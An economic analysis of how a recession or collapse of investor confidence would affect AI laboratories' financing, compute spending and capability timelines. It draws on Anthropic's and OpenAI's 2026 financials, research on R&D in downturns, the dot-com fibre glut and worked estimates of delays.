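A recession, or a loss of confidence in AI, shrinks a laboratory's budget, whereas a tariff raises the price of compute but leaves the budget unchanged. Chips may become cheaper, because other buyers have less money too. A smaller budget also reduces hiring. Losing 10% of both staff and compute lowers a laboratory's research effort by 10%, compared with about 7% for losing compute alone.

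In the worked cases below, a year of flat spending delays AI capabilities by six to twelve months. If spending instead grows at half its usual rate for five years, the delay is about a year and a half to two years.

### How laboratories pay for research

Anthropic and OpenAI both get money from customers, investors, suppliers and lenders, but in very different proportions. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, and it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts that spending at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million after $2 billion of non-cash charges, so revenue now covers nearly all of its running costs.

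OpenAI needs its investors far more. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss was more than $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, so investors were covering about half of its costs. Google DeepMind's parent company can pay for research out of profits from advertising and cloud computing.

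Selling shares has given Anthropic a large reserve. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its first public share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Under the terms in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic was selling about 97% of the shares itself, so it kept nearly all of the money.

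Suppliers also lend to their customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it.

Other companies do most of the borrowing. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the owners of the data centres borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. By November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. That equals 13 years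 of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

### What would hold in a downturn

Cash in the bank is the safest of these sources, and customers' spending is one of the least certain. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which found that the value expected from AI had not arrived.

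Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not customers use the chips. It expects to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months to September 2027. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $68 billion over that year, and Anthropic would have to pay salaries and everything else out of its reserve. The reserve could cover one such year but not several, because more than $800 billion of commitments fall due later.

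These commitments could protect research at first. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion, about 27% of its compute bill, on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If those customers cut their use by a third and the company moved the idle chips to research, its research compute would rise by about 12%, assuming all its other compute already went to research. A laboratory that rented chips by the day would be more likely to stop renting the idle ones.

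Later deliveries are much less secure. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is in contracts that one side can end or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027. Anthropic warns investors that some suppliers rely on outside lenders, and that if loans become unavailable, capacity may come late, cost more or never arrive. Its contracts with SpaceX, which cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, allow either side to leave with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic could use that clause to save money in a slump, or SpaceX could use it during a shortage to sell the chips to someone else.

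Debt has already become scarcer. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. Neoclouds, which borrow to buy chips and rent them out, are the most exposed. Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that lenders now ask whether a borrower could repay if the price of compute fell, because the chips that secure the loans lose value faster than borrowers pay the loans down.

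### A general recession or a loss of confidence in AI

In a general recession, customers have less to spend. The American economy shrank by about 4% in the 2008–2009 recession, which is small compared with revenue that has been rising twelvefold a year. Some companies would cut their AI budgets, while others might buy more AI to employ fewer people. Central banks usually lower interest rates, which helps borrowers that lenders still trust.

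If investors lose confidence in AI but not in the wider economy, customers may go on using AI as before, but AI companies find it hard to sell new shares and lenders withdraw. Data centre owners that go bankrupt put their chips on the market, and chip rental prices fall. Autumn 2026 looked like a mild version of this, limited to weaker borrowers, since Anthropic could still raise a record sum in November.

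OpenAI would probably suffer more from a loss of investor confidence, because investors cover so much of its spending. If they stopped funding it and it had no reserve, it would have to halve its costs. Anthropic is more vulnerable to customers cutting their spending. Both shocks can also happen together, because a fall in AI shares would make households poorer and reduce spending elsewhere.

### How revenue buys the next model

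A laboratory with better models earns more, and it can spend the extra revenue on compute for still better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model of AI progress, where output can mean either the whole economy's or one company's revenue. They assume that compute and data accumulate in proportion to output. Progress then sustains itself if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1:

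- **Research by AI.** Better algorithms make better models, which help to find better algorithms.
- **Training compute and data.** Revenue pays for larger training runs and more data, which improve models directly.
- **Research compute.** Revenue pays for experiments and research agents, which improve algorithms.

The strength of each channel is a product of elasticities. The second channel runs partly through training compute. A 1% rise in training compute adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so this part alone would sustain itself if each point raised revenue by about 15%.

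Anthropic's accounts give a crude estimate of the real figure. Open models trail closed ones by eight points, or four months, which implies a gain of 24 points a year. If Anthropic's models gained that much in the year to September 2026, its twelvefold rise in revenue was about 11% per point. The strength of the training channel is 0.68. With an output elasticity of 0.6 and an r of 1, research compute adds 0.41, for a total of 1.09 even without research by AI.

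At that strength, a shortfall would persist. By the calculation for a one-off cut, a laboratory that lost a fifth of its compute would end up with a model 2.3 points weaker. It would then lose about 21% of its revenue and buy about a fifth less compute in the next round.

The estimate is probably too high, because it attributes all revenue growth to better models. Revenue also grew because many companies were still learning to use existing models and others switched from competitors. If better models explain half of the growth, measured in logarithms, the strength is about 0.54, and each round's loss is about half of the previous one. In a downturn that hits every laboratory at once, customers also have no better model to switch to, so each laboratory loses less revenue than if it fell behind alone.

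Investors let a laboratory buy chips years before customers pay for them, so its compute in a given year isn't limited by that year's revenue. This is how OpenAI can spend twice what it earns. If investors withdraw, compute has to fall to what revenue can support, and only then does the loop between revenue and compute determine how fast compute grows.

### Research spending in past recessions

Private research spending usually falls in a recession. In theory it should rise, because companies that can sell less give up less by moving people from production to research. Gadi Barlevy, in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), attributes the fall partly to copying. If rivals will soon imitate an invention, the inventor earns most of the profit early and does better to launch it in a boom. AI laboratories are only months ahead of one another, so this argument applies fairly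 well to them.

Access to credit also affects how research spending responds to a recession. Philippe Aghion and others studied about 13,000 French firms between 1993 and 2004 in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012). Firms that could borrow easily put a larger share of their investment into research in bad years. Among firms that could not, the share fell sharply in recessions and rose by less in recoveries, so they never made up the loss. The pattern appeared only in industries that rely on outside finance or own few physical assets to offer as security, and both are true of an AI laboratory that rents its chips.

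*Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), by James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen, covers the dot-com period. Privately funded industrial research in the United States rose from about 1.4% of GDP in 1994 to 1.9% in 2000, then fell to about 1.7%. The paper found that cash flow and share sales strongly affected research at young high-technology firms but not at mature ones, and that the supply of finance could explain most of the research boom.

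That fall was about a tenth. Compute growing 3.3-fold a year would make that up in a month, so for AI the larger loss would be the growth that did not happen. Cash reserves can reduce that loss. Brown and Petersen (2011) estimated that the firms most likely to have trouble raising money used cash to smooth out about 75% of the swings in their research spending between 1998 and 2002. Anthropic's reserve would let it do the same for a year or two.

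### What the dot-com collapse left behind

In the late 1990s, telephone and network companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, expecting Internet traffic to grow far faster than it did. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman showed that traffic was roughly doubling each year, not every hundred days as people in the industry often claimed. After the crash most of the fibre lay unused. Global Crossing, which had reported assets of about $22 billion, went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

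Investors lost their money, but the cables stayed in the ground and traffic kept growing. New owners who had paid very little could offer capacity cheaply, and the online video and cloud companies of the following decade used it. The crash hurt the companies that built the network much more than the people who later relied on it.

Chips left over from a crash would be less useful than leftover fibre. Fibre works for decades, and owners can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Feeley notes that the rental price of an H100 fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, even during a boom. A chip left idle for three years after a crash would lose most of its value, but the building and its grid connection would not, and Feeley expects creditors to recover the most from those. Buyers with money would therefore be able to get cheap compute for only a short time.

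A crash could also reduce the later supply of chips, because memory makers and chip factories that cancelled expansions would need years to add that capacity. The recovery could therefore begin with cheap old chips and a shortage of new ones. The AI boom is also larger than earlier ones by Parekh's figures, which put peak investment at 3.6% of American GDP for AI, 2.2% for the railways and 1.1% for the Internet and telecommunications.

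### Two worked cases

Suppose a laboratory's compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year. If each dollar buys 40% more compute every year, spending on compute must grow about 2.4-fold a year. Suppose also that staff grow 2.3-fold a year, compute's share of research costs is 0.67, and the returns to research are 0.95.

In the first case, spending on compute stays flat for one year and then grows at its old rate. Compute grows by 40% that year instead of 230%, and from then on the laboratory has 42% of the compute it would have had. In the second case, the growth rate of spending halves for five years, to about 1.5-fold a year, so compute grows 2.1-fold a year. After the five years, the laboratory has 12% of the compute it would have had. The delays below apply to capabilities due after the slump, once algorithms have adjusted to the smaller inputs.

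| Assumption | Flat for one year | Growth halved for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring continues as before | 8 months | 19 months |
| Hiring slows as much as spending | 9 months | 23 months |
| Hiring slows, and compute stays 30% cheaper than it would have been | 6 months | 19 months |

Cheaper chips help most in a short slump, and they help only if the laboratory can buy at the new price. A laboratory bound by old fixed-price contracts would get no more compute for a flat budget. If it also stopped hiring, the delay could reach 12 months.

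Delays build up gradually during the longer slump. If hiring slows too, a capability that would otherwise be two years away arrives about 14 months late. The cases leave out the feedback between model quality and revenue. If weaker models brought in less money, both delays would be longer.

### Would a crash change AI timelines much?

Those who expect a long delay argue that recent progress depended on exceptional growth in compute. Benjamin Todd of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that this growth can last until about 2030, after which limits on money, power and chip production will slow it. On that view, a crash would end a period of unusually fast progress early. The effect could be large, since in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast one-month tasks arrive four years late under OpenAI's own spending plans, even without a crash.

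*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, has an optional version in which investors are unsure how much compute it takes to automate work. They invest less than they would if they knew, which slows AI development, and they revise their beliefs as results come in. A disappointing AI system could therefore lower investment even if nothing else had gone wrong. GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive, so laboratories could not simply double their spending after a slump to catch up.

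Others expect investment to continue. Parekh reads the tightening of credit in autumn 2026 as a sign that companies will build the same data centres, but more slowly and with more careful financing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can get through a year without new investment.

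A crash would cause the shortest delays for the capabilities closest to arriving, because they depend mostly on chips that labs have installed or that suppliers are about to deliver. Better AI research agents could also make up for some of the lost growth in compute.

The leading laboratories might also take a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, which is under a tenth of the 20 million or so in the world by ChinaTalk's count. Most AI compute is used for other work, and its owners could sell much of it if they needed cash. If a crash held growth in the world's total to 40% a year, OpenAI could keep expanding 3.3-fold a year for about two years before it held half of all AI compute, provided it could pay. After that it could grow only as fast as the world built new capacity. Epoch AI thinks this construction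 would have to accelerate for today's scaling to continue, even though AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year.
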